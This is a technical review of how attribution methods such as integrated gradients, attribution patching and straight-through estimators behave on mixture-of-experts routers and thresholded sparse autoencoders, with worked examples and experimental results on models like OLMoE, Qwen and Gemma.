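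Integrated gradients can be computed through a router without any warning that completeness may fail. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define attribution along a path for any function that has derivatives almost everywhere on that path, and a network with a router meets that condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists a stronger condition, differentiability along the whole path, among the assumptions for completeness, although completeness still holds if the function has kinks.

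Software approximates the integral with a sum over n points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise users to compare the total attribution with the change in output and to add points if the two don't match. Adding points reduces errors from coarse sampling, but it can't recover a jump in the output.

The point came up in an online discussion of Gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is. The paper introducing them had warned that their discontinuity causes problems for integrated gradients. One reader doubted this, arguing that with enough points, some would lie close to the jump on both sides, so the error would be small. The reader agreed with the warning after another participant replied that the method uses only the derivatives at those points, and a jump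 between the points doesn't change those derivatives.

For p above 1, a ReLU that starts at 1 outputs p − 1, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs p. Both output zero below 1. Their slopes are 0 below 1 and 1 above it, so integrated gradients from p = 0 to p = 2 give 1 for both. This matches the ReLU's rise of 1, but the JumpReLU rises by 2 because it also jumps by 1 at the threshold. Adding points locates the change of slope more precisely, but the estimate for the JumpReLU still converges to 1. The argument that more points would capture the jump would hold for a method that compared the outputs at neighbouring points, since one of those differences would contain the jump.

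### The experiment on OLMoE

Nguyen had OLMoE answer questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. For each answer token, Nguyen used integrated gradients to attribute its logit to the embeddings of all the tokens before it, along a straight path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones. Nguyen compared two versions of the method on 60 questions. In one, the router chose experts again at every point on the path. In the other, the experts were fixed to those chosen for the real input, while the gate weights still varied.

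To measure the failure of completeness, Nguyen adds up the gaps for all the tokens in an answer and divides by the total change in their logits:

residual = Σₜ |Σᵢ Aᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − (fₜ(x) − fₜ(x₀))| / Σₜ |fₜ(x) − fₜ(x₀)|

Here Aᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the attribution of answer token t to input i, fₜ is that token's logit, and x₀ is the baseline. A residual of zero means the attributions are complete. The residual can exceed 100% if a coarse sum overshoots.

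The median residual was 56% at 20 points, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200 when the routing was recomputed. When the routing was held fixed, the median fell smoothly from 37% at 50 points to 17% at 200. Holding the routing fixed gave a lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 at 200.

Nguyen concludes that the discrete selection is the main source of the residual. The comparison supports this, because the two versions differ only in the selection, but it doesn't show how much of the residual comes from missing jumps. If jumps were the only problem, the residual would be nearly constant once there were enough points. Instead, it more than doubled between 20 and 50 points and then fell by more than half, so errors in approximating the integral must also be large. Switching probably adds to these errors, because the gradient also changes abruptly at every switch, and 200 points may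 miss many of the short stretches between switches. Fixing the experts removes both the jumps and these abrupt changes.

The 47% at 200 points is therefore not an estimate of the share of the output due to jumps. Measuring that share would require either using many more points, until the residual settled, or finding each switch and recording the output on both sides of it.

To check the code, Nguyen ran it on a linear model, where it recovered the correct attributions to within one part in 100,000. The test makes a programming error less likely, but it can't show how many points OLMoE needs, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere and needs only one.

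### Other models

Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B gave similar results. With recomputed routing, the residual was large and fluctuated as the number of points grew. Fixing the experts changed it substantially but didn't bring it down to a clear minimum. Nguyen mentions other architectures where the contrast is much clearer, with a stable residual when routing is recomputed and almost none when it is fixed, but doesn't name them or give figures. Routing therefore seems to affect completeness in general, by an amount that depends on the model.

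Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion language model from Guide Labs, where Nguyen works. Such a model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several rounds. Its discrete choice is the order in which it fills them. Nguyen recorded that order during generation and replayed it, so it stayed the same along the whole path. The table gives the residual as a percentage for two variants of the model.

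| Points on the path | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 97 | 88 | 47 | 26 | 18 | not run | not run | not run |
| Instruct | 128 | 72 | 74 | 27 | 21 | 24 | 15 | 13 |

The residual mostly falls as points are added, as expected without jumps, although the Instruct variant's residual rises at 32 and 512 points. This is weaker evidence than the OLMoE experiment because the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so Nguyen compares only the shapes of the curves.

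Steerling's residual declines slowly even though its choices are fixed. It is still 13% after 2,048 points, far more points than the 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient. The 17% residual that remained on OLMoE with fixed routing could therefore be ordinary approximation error.

### What fixed routing leaves out

Fixing the experts lowers the residual by changing the function that the method explains. Let S be the set of experts selected at the real input, and F_S the model that always uses that set. If F_S is continuous along the path, its attributions sum to

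F_S(x) − F_S(x′)

F_S and F give the same output at the real input but generally not at the baseline, because the original model would have chosen other experts there.

In the two-score network, the second score is selected at the input t = 3. With that selection fixed along the whole path, y = 3t rises from 0 to 9 and t receives an attribution of 9, which is complete for the fixed network. But the real network selects the first score at t = 0 and outputs 2 there, so its output changes by 7. The attribution is therefore 2 too high, whereas it was 4 too low when the selection was recomputed.

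The same difference may affect the figures for OLMoE. Nguyen doesn't specify whether the baseline logit in the fixed version comes from the model with its experts fixed or from the ordinary model. If it comes from the ordinary model, part of the remaining 17% is a mismatch between two baselines, and extra points wouldn't remove it.

With fixed routing, an attribution measures how much each token contributed, given the experts that the full input selected. It includes the token's effect on the gate weights but not its effect on which experts are selected. If a word matters mainly because it causes later tokens to be routed to experts that handle computer code, deleting it could change the answer completely, yet its attribution under fixed routing might be small.

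Nguyen argues that an attribution has a definite meaning only when the analyst states five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generated it, and which inputs can receive credit. Nguyen calls this list an attribution contract. Whether to keep the experts fixed or recompute them falls under the second item, and Nguyen doesn't treat either option as the correct one.

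Such choices can change which tokens look important. In another test on 120 questions with OLMoE, Nguyen kept the earlier tokens of the model's answer fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking, and the two top-five lists overlapped by 56% on average. Nguyen does not report this comparison for fixed and recomputed experts, so the results show that fixing the experts makes the total more accurate, but not whether it changes which tokens look important.

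### Rankings from incomplete attributions

A user who only wants to know which tokens matter most may not need the attributions to add up. Nguyen tested OLMoE's attribution rankings with a deletion test, which removes tokens from the input in order of attribution and records how the target's logit changes, and an insertion test, which reveals them in the same order. Each test changed 12 positions and compared the result with five random orders. The attribution ranking did better than random on 91% of the target tokens for deletion and 78% for insertion.

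The deletion and insertion tests rerun the model on each changed input. Nguyen held nothing fixed in these tests, so the router can choose different experts. The rankings are therefore informative about the total effect of removing a token, even though the method ignores every jump along its path.

However, beating a random order is a low standard, because a ranking with no information would do so on about half the targets. The tests include no comparison with fixed routing or with a single gradient at the input, so they don't show that averaging along the path was worth the extra computation.

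Attributions with larger residuals also gave only slightly worse rankings. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the advantage over random orders was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so a user can't rely on the completeness check to decide which rankings to trust.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than guessing on certain tasks, such as finding features that a model relies on by mistake. Nguyen points out that integrated gradients aren't complete on a mixture-of-experts model with recomputed routing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, but that is no reason to expect them to succeed on those tasks.

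### Dividing a jump among the inputs

Evaluating the output on both sides of each switch measures the missing jumps. Adding them restores the correct total but doesn't determine which inputs should get the credit. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) solve this problem for one kind of boundary. They worked at a company that builds lending models, which often combine neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where an input passes a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary integrated gradients assign no credit.

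Their method finds every point at which the path crosses a threshold. If input i has the threshold θ, the crossing is at

α = (θ − x′ᵢ) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

It then splits the function along the path into a continuous part and a part made up only of jumps. It applies ordinary integrated gradients to the continuous part and attributes each jump entirely to the input that crossed its threshold. For example, if a loan applicant's score jumps by 10 points when income passes a threshold, income receives all 10 points.

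To justify this rule, Merrill and colleagues replace the jump with a continuous slope and make it increasingly steep. The gradient on the slope points straight across the boundary. Since the boundary is perpendicular to the income axis, only income gets credit, whatever direction the path takes. Merrill and colleagues also prove that, if every boundary is perpendicular to an axis, the full method is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms.

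Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) explain in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that when a path crosses two thresholds at the same point, the method uses Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could cross. Suppose the output is 0 before both crossings, 1 if only the first input has crossed, 3 if only the second has, and 10 if both have. The first input adds 1 if it crosses first and 7 if it crosses second, so it receives the average, 4. The second adds 3 if it crosses first and 9 if it crosses second, so it receives 6.

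Simultaneous crossings should be rare for a single router. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that a random perturbation almost surely reaches a tie between two experts before it reaches a tie among three or more. The difficulty for routers is the angle of the boundary. Experts i and j tie where

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x = bⱼ − bᵢ

This boundary is perpendicular to wᵢ − wⱼ. It is therefore perpendicular to a coordinate axis only if the two experts' weights differ in a single coordinate, and nothing in training favors that.

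Whether a boundary lines up with an axis also depends on which variables are treated as inputs. If the inputs are an SAE's scores, each JumpReLU threshold involves only one score, so the method of Merrill and colleagues applies. This choice doesn't help under TopK, because the boundary where two scores are equal runs diagonally between their axes.

Merrill and colleagues describe an extension to tilted boundaries informally, in which credit follows the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If n is that direction and Δ is the whole change from baseline to input, the steep-slope argument gives input i the share

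nᵢΔᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼΔⱼ

Suppose that in the two-score network the first score falls from 3 to 1 while t rises from 0 to 3. They tie at 1.8, where y jumps from 1.8 to 5.4. The direction perpendicular to the tie line is (−1, 1). Multiplying it by the change (−2, 3), component by component, gives 2 and 3, so the first score receives 2/5 of the 3.6 jump and t receives 3/5. The credits are then as follows.

| | First score | t | Total |
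|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous change | −1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Share of the jump | 1.44 | 2.16 | 3.6 |
| Attribution | 0.24 | 5.76 | 6 |

The total matches the real change in y, from 3 to 9. The division seems reasonable, since the first score's fall helped cause the switch. But Merrill and colleagues warn that other ways of smoothing the jump would divide it differently, and their uniqueness proof doesn't extend to tilted boundaries. The shares therefore depend on which smoothing is chosen, even though the size of the jump doesn't.

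This would take considerably more work for a language model than for a tree. A tree's thresholds can be read from its rules, but a language model's boundary is a curved surface in the space of token embeddings. An analyst would have to search for each crossing and differentiate the gap between the two experts' scores to find the boundary's direction there. Every token has its own crossings at every mixture-of-experts layer, and a jump in one layer can make later routers switch at the same point on the path. Neither Merrill and colleagues nor Nguyen tried the method on a router. An analyst interested in one particular switch can skip the path and compute how the output would change if one expert replaced another.

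## Predicting the effect of replacing an expert

When one expert replaces another, the input to every later layer changes, so later routers may switch experts too. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts by hand in two language models and predicted how far each replacement would shift the model's preference between two answers. Their predictor adds an estimate of the later switches to an estimate from derivatives.

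### The intervention

The two models are Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it. In each mixture-of-experts layer, Qwen selects 8 of 256 experts per token and Gemma selects 8 of 128. Both models answered the same 158 multiple-choice questions from three public tests of academic knowledge: 56 from MMLU-Pro, 52 from SuperGPQA and 50 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

Xu and colleagues intervened at three layers of each model, and only at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they replaced the strongest, fourth-strongest or weakest of the eight selected experts with one of the 16 highest-scoring unselected ones, which gives 48 possible replacements per layer. They also sampled 32 combinations of replacements for each question, half at two layers and half at all three. The gate weights adjust to the new set of experts. Outside the three layers, the routers select experts without intervention.

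The outcome is a logit difference:

F = ℓ_a − ℓ_b

Here ℓ_a is the logit of the correct answer, and ℓ_b is the logit of the highest-scoring alternative in the unmodified run. The effect of a replacement is the change in F. Both tokens stay fixed throughout, because changing the alternative would introduce a second kind of switch besides the one being studied.

### Second-order estimates

An expert is either replaced or not, so taking a derivative requires a continuous path between the two states. Xu and colleagues mix the layer's output under the original experts with its output under the new ones, in proportions 1 − λ and λ. If f(λ) is the logit difference along this path, the true effect is f(1) − f(0). Attribution patching estimates this effect as f′(0), and the simplest second-order estimate is f′(0) + ½ f″(0).

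The second-order correction comes from Zhang and Wang, who developed it for ordinary patching. The full matrix of second derivatives, H, would be far too large to compute, but the correction needs only its product with the patch δ. To get that product, they take the gradient, multiply it by δ to obtain a single number, and differentiate that number. They can also split the patch into K steps and recompute both derivatives at each:

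Δ̂_K = Σ [f′(j/K)/K + f″(j/K)/(2K²)], summed over j from 0 to K − 1

If the third derivative is at most M in absolute value, the error with K steps is at most M/(6K²), so using five steps instead of one makes this bound 25 times smaller.

Splitting the patch into steps matters most when the patch is large. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Attribution patching had an error of 22.3% on Pythia-410M. A single second-order step overshot and raised the error to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%. On GPT-2, the corresponding errors were 18.1%, 12.0% and 3.0%.

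The correction must also use the curvature of the whole network. Correcting a neuron's estimate with only the curvature of its own activation function gave errors above 750%. The network-level correction can recover components that attribution patching ranks too low. One attention head in GPT-2, known to detect repeated words, ranked 7th by true effect, 27th by attribution patching, and 12th after the correction.

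These gains depend on a smooth path. With more steps, the curvature terms shrink and the sum approaches the integral of f′. That integral leaves out the jumps in f, even though Xu and colleagues recompute the routing at every step.

### Estimating the later switches

To estimate the jumps, Xu and colleagues first run the unmodified model on the prompt. They record each router's scores and the outputs of its candidate experts, including those it didn't select. They also compute, to first order, how a change in one expert layer's output would affect later router scores and the final logit difference. These quantities form a simplified response model that they can reuse for every replacement on that prompt.

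Let g_s be the function that turns the scores of router s into gate weights, with zeros for unselected experts. If z_s are the original scores and d_s the predicted changes in them, the response model computes

r_s = g_s(z_s + d_s) − g_s(z_s) − L_s d_s

where L_s is the derivative of g_s at the original scores. Subtracting the last term avoids double counting, because the recorded derivatives already include small changes in the weights. At an edited layer, g_s uses the assigned experts, so r_s is nonzero there even if the scores haven't changed.

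The calculation then moves through the layers in order:

d_t = Σ H_ts r_s, summed over earlier layers s

S = Σ R_s r_s, summed over all layers s

H_ts converts the changed weights at layer s into score changes at router t, and R_s converts them into a change in the logit difference. Both contain the recorded expert outputs, so they account for what a newly selected expert would have produced on the original input. A gradient omits this contribution.

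Xu and colleagues run this calculation twice. In S_nat, later routers apply their selection rule to the predicted scores. In S_fix, they keep their original experts but may change the weights. The final prediction adds the difference to the one-step second-order estimate:

Δ̂ = f′(0) + ½ f″(0) + S_nat − S_fix

Taking the difference removes the smooth part of the response, which the second-order estimate already covers. The formula has no parameters fitted to measured interventions.

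Suppose there is one edited layer and one later router, and each uses a single expert with a weight of 1. The replacement changes the later router's score for expert A from 2.0 to 1.8 and its score for expert B from 1.9 to 2.0. Apart from any switch, the replacement raises the logit difference by 0.2, so S_fix is 0.2. In S_nat, B displaces A. If A's output adds 1.0 to the logit difference and B's adds 0.4, the switch subtracts 0.6, so S_nat is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the second-order estimate is 0.25, the final prediction is 0.25 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.35, which has the opposite sign from the second-order estimate.

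Li's margin graph also predicts all the scores and then reapplies the selection rule. In that method, passing the resulting jump on to the model made output predictions worse, because the model's own activation had hardly changed. With expert replacement, the model runs a different expert, so later layers do receive the jump.

### Errors and rankings

The table gives the mean absolute error in logits on 13 replacements per question, nine single and four combined. The "no change" column shows the error from predicting that the replacement has no effect.

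| Model and questions | No change | Attribution patching | Second order, 1 step | Second order, 5 steps | Full predictor | Reduction from 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0629 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60.0% |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0521 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63.0% |
| Qwen, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0334 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 61.7% |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1209 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47.4% |
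| Gemma, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0790 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43.0% |
| Gemma, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0836 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22.4% |

On Qwen, curvature explains little of attribution patching's error, and most of the improvement comes from estimating later switches. Curvature matters more on Gemma. The smallest gain is on Gemma's HLE questions, where the full predictor did better on 36 of 50. The gain is probably small partly because the full predictor builds on the one-step estimate, which is clearly worse than the five-step estimate on these questions.

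An analyst might use such predictions to decide which interventions to run. On 24 of the questions, each method had to pick the five combinations, out of 32, with the largest effects. Random picks would find 15.6% of the true top five on average.

| Method | Qwen, error | Qwen, top five found | Gemma, error | Gemma, top five found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0687 | 54.2% | 0.1741 | 62.5% |
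| Second order, 1 step | 0.0579 | 65.8% | 0.1260 | 71.7% |
| Second order, 5 steps | 0.0553 | 63.3% | 0.1215 | 78.3% |
| Response model alone (S_nat) | 0.0396 | 71.7% | 0.1256 | 65.0% |
| Full predictor | 0.0304 | 79.2% | 0.0717 | 83.3% |
| Sum of measured single effects | 0.0483 | 69.2% | 0.0914 | 76.7% |

The full predictor beats five steps by 15.8 percentage points on Qwen (standard error 6.5) and by 5.0 points on Gemma (standard error 4.5), though the Gemma difference could be chance. In some of its misses, the full predictor picked a combination with nearly the same effect as the correct one. The five combinations it chose had 93.1% of the largest possible total effect on Qwen and 97.5% on Gemma, compared with 84.3% and 93.5% for five steps.

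For the last row of the table, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each replacement on its own and added up the results. This sum was less accurate than the full predictor. Each measured effect includes the switches that one replacement causes alone, but two replacements together can push a later router across a boundary that neither would reach separately.

Measurements could also be used to correct the estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* runs a small sample of interventions and uses their median error to adjust the remaining estimates. On repeated prompts for one task, it learns each component's typical error. This doesn't require a smooth path, but it relies on errors recurring, which they may not do here because the size of a jump depends on which experts switch.

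### Holding the later experts fixed

To test whether later switches cause the five-step estimate's error, Xu and colleagues reran the real models with the later sets of experts fixed to the original ones. The gate weights and everything else could still change.

| | Qwen, free | Qwen, fixed | Gemma, free | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the five-step estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
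| Mean size of the true effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Top five found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Holding the later experts fixed reduced the baseline's error by a factor of about 220 on Qwen and 88 on Gemma. The mean effect of replacing an expert kept 91.2% of its size on Qwen and 92.8% on Gemma, so smaller effects alone don't explain the drop in error.

The 91.2% compares average sizes, and a later switch can make one effect larger and another smaller, so it doesn't follow that later switches account for only 8.8% of the effects. For the same replacement on Qwen, the effects with free and fixed experts differed by 0.0583 on average, more than half the mean effect. On Gemma they differed by 0.1233.

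These differences are close to the five-step errors of 0.0553 and 0.1215. This suggests that the five-step estimate mostly predicts what would happen if the later experts stayed fixed, even though it lets them change at every step. On eight combinations per question, increasing the steps from five to twenty lowered Qwen's error by only 0.00001, to 0.05691, and Gemma's by about 1.5%, to 0.11344, which supports this interpretation. The full predictor's errors on the same combinations were 0.03156 for Qwen and 0.06907 for Gemma.

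This agrees with Nguyen's finding that fixing the experts lowers the completeness residual of integrated gradients. Here almost no error remains without the switches, probably because the path between two sets of experts is much easier to approximate than one from an empty input to a full prompt.

At least one later layer also changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma. The full predictor captures only part of the consequences, lowering the five-step error on these combinations by 45% on Qwen and 41% on Gemma. Its response model uses expert outputs and derivatives from the unmodified run, which become less accurate as the replacement changes the activations more.

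### Cost and numerical precision

Running the edited model gives the exact effect and is much faster than estimating it. For 32 combinations on Qwen, direct runs took 2.3 seconds on an A100 GPU. Building the response model took 67.3 seconds and computing the one-step estimates took another 44.3, which together is about 48 times as long. On Gemma, the ratio was about 38. The method therefore helps to explain where the error comes from, but it isn't yet a practical way to search for important experts.

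The full predictor needs new derivatives for every combination. Once built, the response model alone could evaluate many more combinations with little compute, but on Gemma it found fewer of the top five than the five-step estimate did.

The main results also depend on 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier runs with BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, the full predictor lowered the five-step error on MMLU-Pro by only 6% on Qwen (from 0.1281 to 0.1199) and 14% on Gemma (from 0.1631 to 0.1396), compared with 60% and 47% in the main experiments. Rounding may add errors that neither method predicts. The experiments cover only three layers, one position and the next token, so they don't show how a replacement would affect a longer answer.

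### Features that lead to an expert

Xu and colleagues assign an expert and trace the effects. It is easier to use gradients to explain why the router selected an expert, because router scores change continuously even where the selection doesn't. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use this continuity to find the SAE features that support each expert's selection.

They differentiate the expert's margin:

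mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

Here sᵢ is the expert's score and τᵢ is the kth largest score among the other experts. For a feature with coefficient z_f and decoder direction d_f, the attribution is

c_if = z_f · (d_f · ∇mᵢ)

Removing the feature should lower the margin by about c_if. Lasy and colleagues score each feature for an expert by averaging its positive attributions over tokens that go to the expert, then subtracting the average over tokens that don't. They assign each feature to at most one expert and keep the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.

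A margin compares an expert's score with that of a particular competitor, but removing a feature can change which competitor is closest. Suppose a router selects one expert, and experts 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.7. A feature contributes 0.5 to each of the first two scores and nothing to the third. Its attribution for expert 1 is zero, because removing it would lower the scores of expert 1 and its nearest competitor equally. But the scores would then be 2.5, 2.3 and 2.7, so the router would select expert 3. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution ignores such changes, as well as the SAE's reconstruction error.

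Their main model is gpt-oss-20b, whose routers select 4 of 32 experts. To test the attribution, they trained a linear classifier to predict routing from the coefficients of features chosen in one of three ways. The first was gradient attribution. The second picked features whose average coefficient was higher when the router selected the expert, and the third picked features whose decoder directions were best aligned with the expert's router weights. Gradient attribution gave the best predictions at all five layers tested and for every number of features, although the three methods converged when the number was large.

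A second test measured whether the features led to useful explanations. One language model wrote a description of each expert from text that activated the expert's features, including text for which the router didn't select the expert. Another model used the description to predict routing on new passages. The table gives the mean F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of positive cases found.

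| Source of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Common tokens for each expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Text where the expert had the most impact on the activation | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting that the router selects the expert would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written from the expert's own passages, without SAE features, scored 0.42, so grouping the text by feature accounts for part of the gain. The descriptions often combine unrelated subjects. For example, one expert's description covers words for bruises and other injuries as well as diodes and resistors.

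The gradient makes these features good candidates for causes of the routing, but neither test shows that they are. A feature that accompanies the real cause could predict the expert just as well and lead to an equally good description. A direct test would remove the feature from the activation, run the model forward to the router and check whether the expert is still selected. Lasy and colleagues report no such ablation.

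### Running the unselected experts

Knowing why a router chose an expert doesn't show whether another choice would have worked better. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested other choices by running sets of experts the router had not selected. They used models' own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping only those with a correct final answer. At each token, they replaced the selected set at one layer with each of 32 alternatives of the same size, sampled from the 32 highest-scoring experts by adding random noise to the scores. They then compared the probabilities the sets gave to the actual next token.

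The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by the average probability under the alternatives.

| | Above 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

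On the hardest tokens, the best alternative raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The corresponding gains were 11.8 points on GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 on OLMoE-1B-7B and 24.9 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on hard tokens. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between the router's set and the best set suggests, because they identified the best set after seeing the correct token. The best of 32 varied sets will usually beat a typical one, even if nothing in the activation indicates which set will be best. The router's set was in the top ten on 36.7% of the hardest tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance, so it was usually an average choice rather than an especially bad one.

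They explain the pattern with the gradient that the router receives in training. If C is the loss on the next token and h the layer's output, the derivative with respect to the score of a selected expert j is

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ · ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − h)

where ∇C is the gradient with respect to h. This compares the expert's output with the layer's current mixture. For an unselected expert, the derivative is zero in these routers, which compute their gate weights from the selected scores alone. Training on that token therefore gives no indication of whether the unselected expert would have lowered the loss.

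To check whether a router could learn better choices, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to favor alternatives that had lowered the loss. On both models tested, this slightly raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a competition problem was correct. However, when they applied the new Qwen router to the old solutions, the probability of the correct token in the hardest group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best alternative grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The small improvement in answers suggests that a router can learn some better choices, but the retraining did not close the gap.

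## Straight-through gradients in thresholds, routers and circuit masks

Ordinary gradients can't train a router's selections, an SAE's threshold or a mask that deletes parts of a model, because the gradient through each of these is zero. Researchers often train them with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the hard choice's derivative with another one. Because the replacement can be nonzero for items that weren't selected, an analyst might hope to use it to measure those items' causal effects.

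### A derivative from another function

Let h be the hard rule that turns scores p into coefficients z, and let s be a function with a usable derivative. A straight-through estimator computes

z = s(p) + stop[h(p) − s(p)]

where stop[·] is a stop-gradient, as in attribution graphs. In the forward pass the two copies of s cancel, so z equals h(p). In the backward pass only the first term counts, and for an output y the software returns

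∂y/∂z · ∂s/∂p

The first factor is a true derivative of the network. The second is the derivative of s, a function that has no effect on the output. The simplest choice is s(p) = p, which passes the gradient straight through to the scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit the name to a 2013 paper by Bengio, Léonard and Courville, but they say the idea is older. The perceptron's learning rule from 1958 is an example, because it trains a network through a step function.

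Ordinary differentiation of TopK returns the mask, so it needs no substitute. Using the identity instead also gives a gradient to scores that TopK drops. In the two-score network, the first score is 2, the second is t, TopK keeps the larger, and y = z₁ + 3z₂. With an identity backward pass, the derivative of y with respect to t is 3 for every t, so the predicted increase in y when t rises by 0.2 is always 0.6. The actual increase is 0 when t starts at 1 and 4.3 when it starts at 1.9.

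The 3 correctly predicts the effect of a different intervention. If an experimenter writes 0.5 into z₂ after TopK has run and leaves z₁ alone, y rises by 1.5 at any t below 2. The coefficient derivatives also predict the effect of the switch if the analyst multiplies them by the changes in the coefficients instead of the changes in the scores: 3 × 2.1 − 1 × 2 = 4.3. The identity substitute therefore measures the effect per unit that an unselected feature would have once it was on, but not whether a change in score would turn it on.

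### Thresholds and the density of scores

For JumpReLU thresholds, the substitute derivative estimates a real quantity, though not one that concerns a single input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train their SAEs with the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of selected features)

For one input, L is flat in a feature's threshold except at a single point. If the score is 1.05, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.04 changes nothing, and raising it to 1.06 removes the feature. The average loss over many inputs is not flat, because any rise in the threshold removes the feature from the inputs whose scores lay just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

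∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | pᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · ρᵢ(θᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the probability density of the feature's score, Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) is the increase in reconstruction error from losing the feature at its threshold, and λ is the penalty saved. The slope is thus the average jump in the loss multiplied by the density of inputs at the jump.

To estimate it, they replace the derivative of the coefficient with respect to the threshold by

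−(θᵢ/ε) · K((pᵢ − θᵢ)/ε)

and use the same expression without θᵢ in the numerator for the feature count. K equals 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so only scores in a window of width ε around the threshold contribute. Averaged over N inputs, the gradient becomes

(1/Nε) Σₐ (Iᵢ(xₐ) − λ) · K((pᵢ(xₐ) − θᵢ)/ε)

This is a kernel density estimate, a standard method that infers a density from the number of nearby samples. Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.5 and the window is 0.2 wide. Of 1,000 inputs, 20 have scores in the window, and their average Iᵢ is 0.8. The estimated density is 20/(1,000 × 0.2) = 0.1, and the gradient is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. Training will lower the threshold because the feature improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty λ.

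A narrow window makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one biases it by including inputs far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well on normalized activations. At that width, a single input's gradient is either zero or 1,000 times its value of Iᵢ − λ. Neither value measures what would happen on that input if the threshold moved by a given amount. The estimate is meaningful as an average over many inputs, whereas an attribution usually concerns one prompt.

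The substitute gradient also applies only to the threshold, so differentiating a JumpReLU SAE on a prompt still gives no gradient to features below their thresholds.

### A soft gate behind a hard one

A substitute can also act on the scores themselves. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model to fine-tune it efficiently. The adapter works like a small TopK SAE whose decoder output is added to the model's activations, but it learns only from the fine-tuning loss and doesn't reconstruct anything.

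To send gradients to unselected features, they multiply each score by the gate

gᵢ = mᵢ + m̃ᵢ − stop[m̃ᵢ], with m̃ = k · softmax(p/τ)

The forward pass uses the hard mask m. The derivative of a coefficient becomes

∂zᵢ/∂pⱼ = mᵢ · [i = j] + pᵢ · ∂m̃ᵢ/∂pⱼ

This is the product rule for a hard selection, except that the second term, which was zero for the mask, now comes from the softmax. The temperature τ controls how sharply the response concentrates near a tie. In the two-score network, the derivative with respect to the unselected score t is q₁q₂(3t − 2)/τ, where q₁ and q₂ are the two softmax values.

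| Backward pass | Derivative at t = 1 | Predicted change in y, t from 1 to 1.2 | Derivative at t = 1.9 | Predicted change in y, t from 1.9 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
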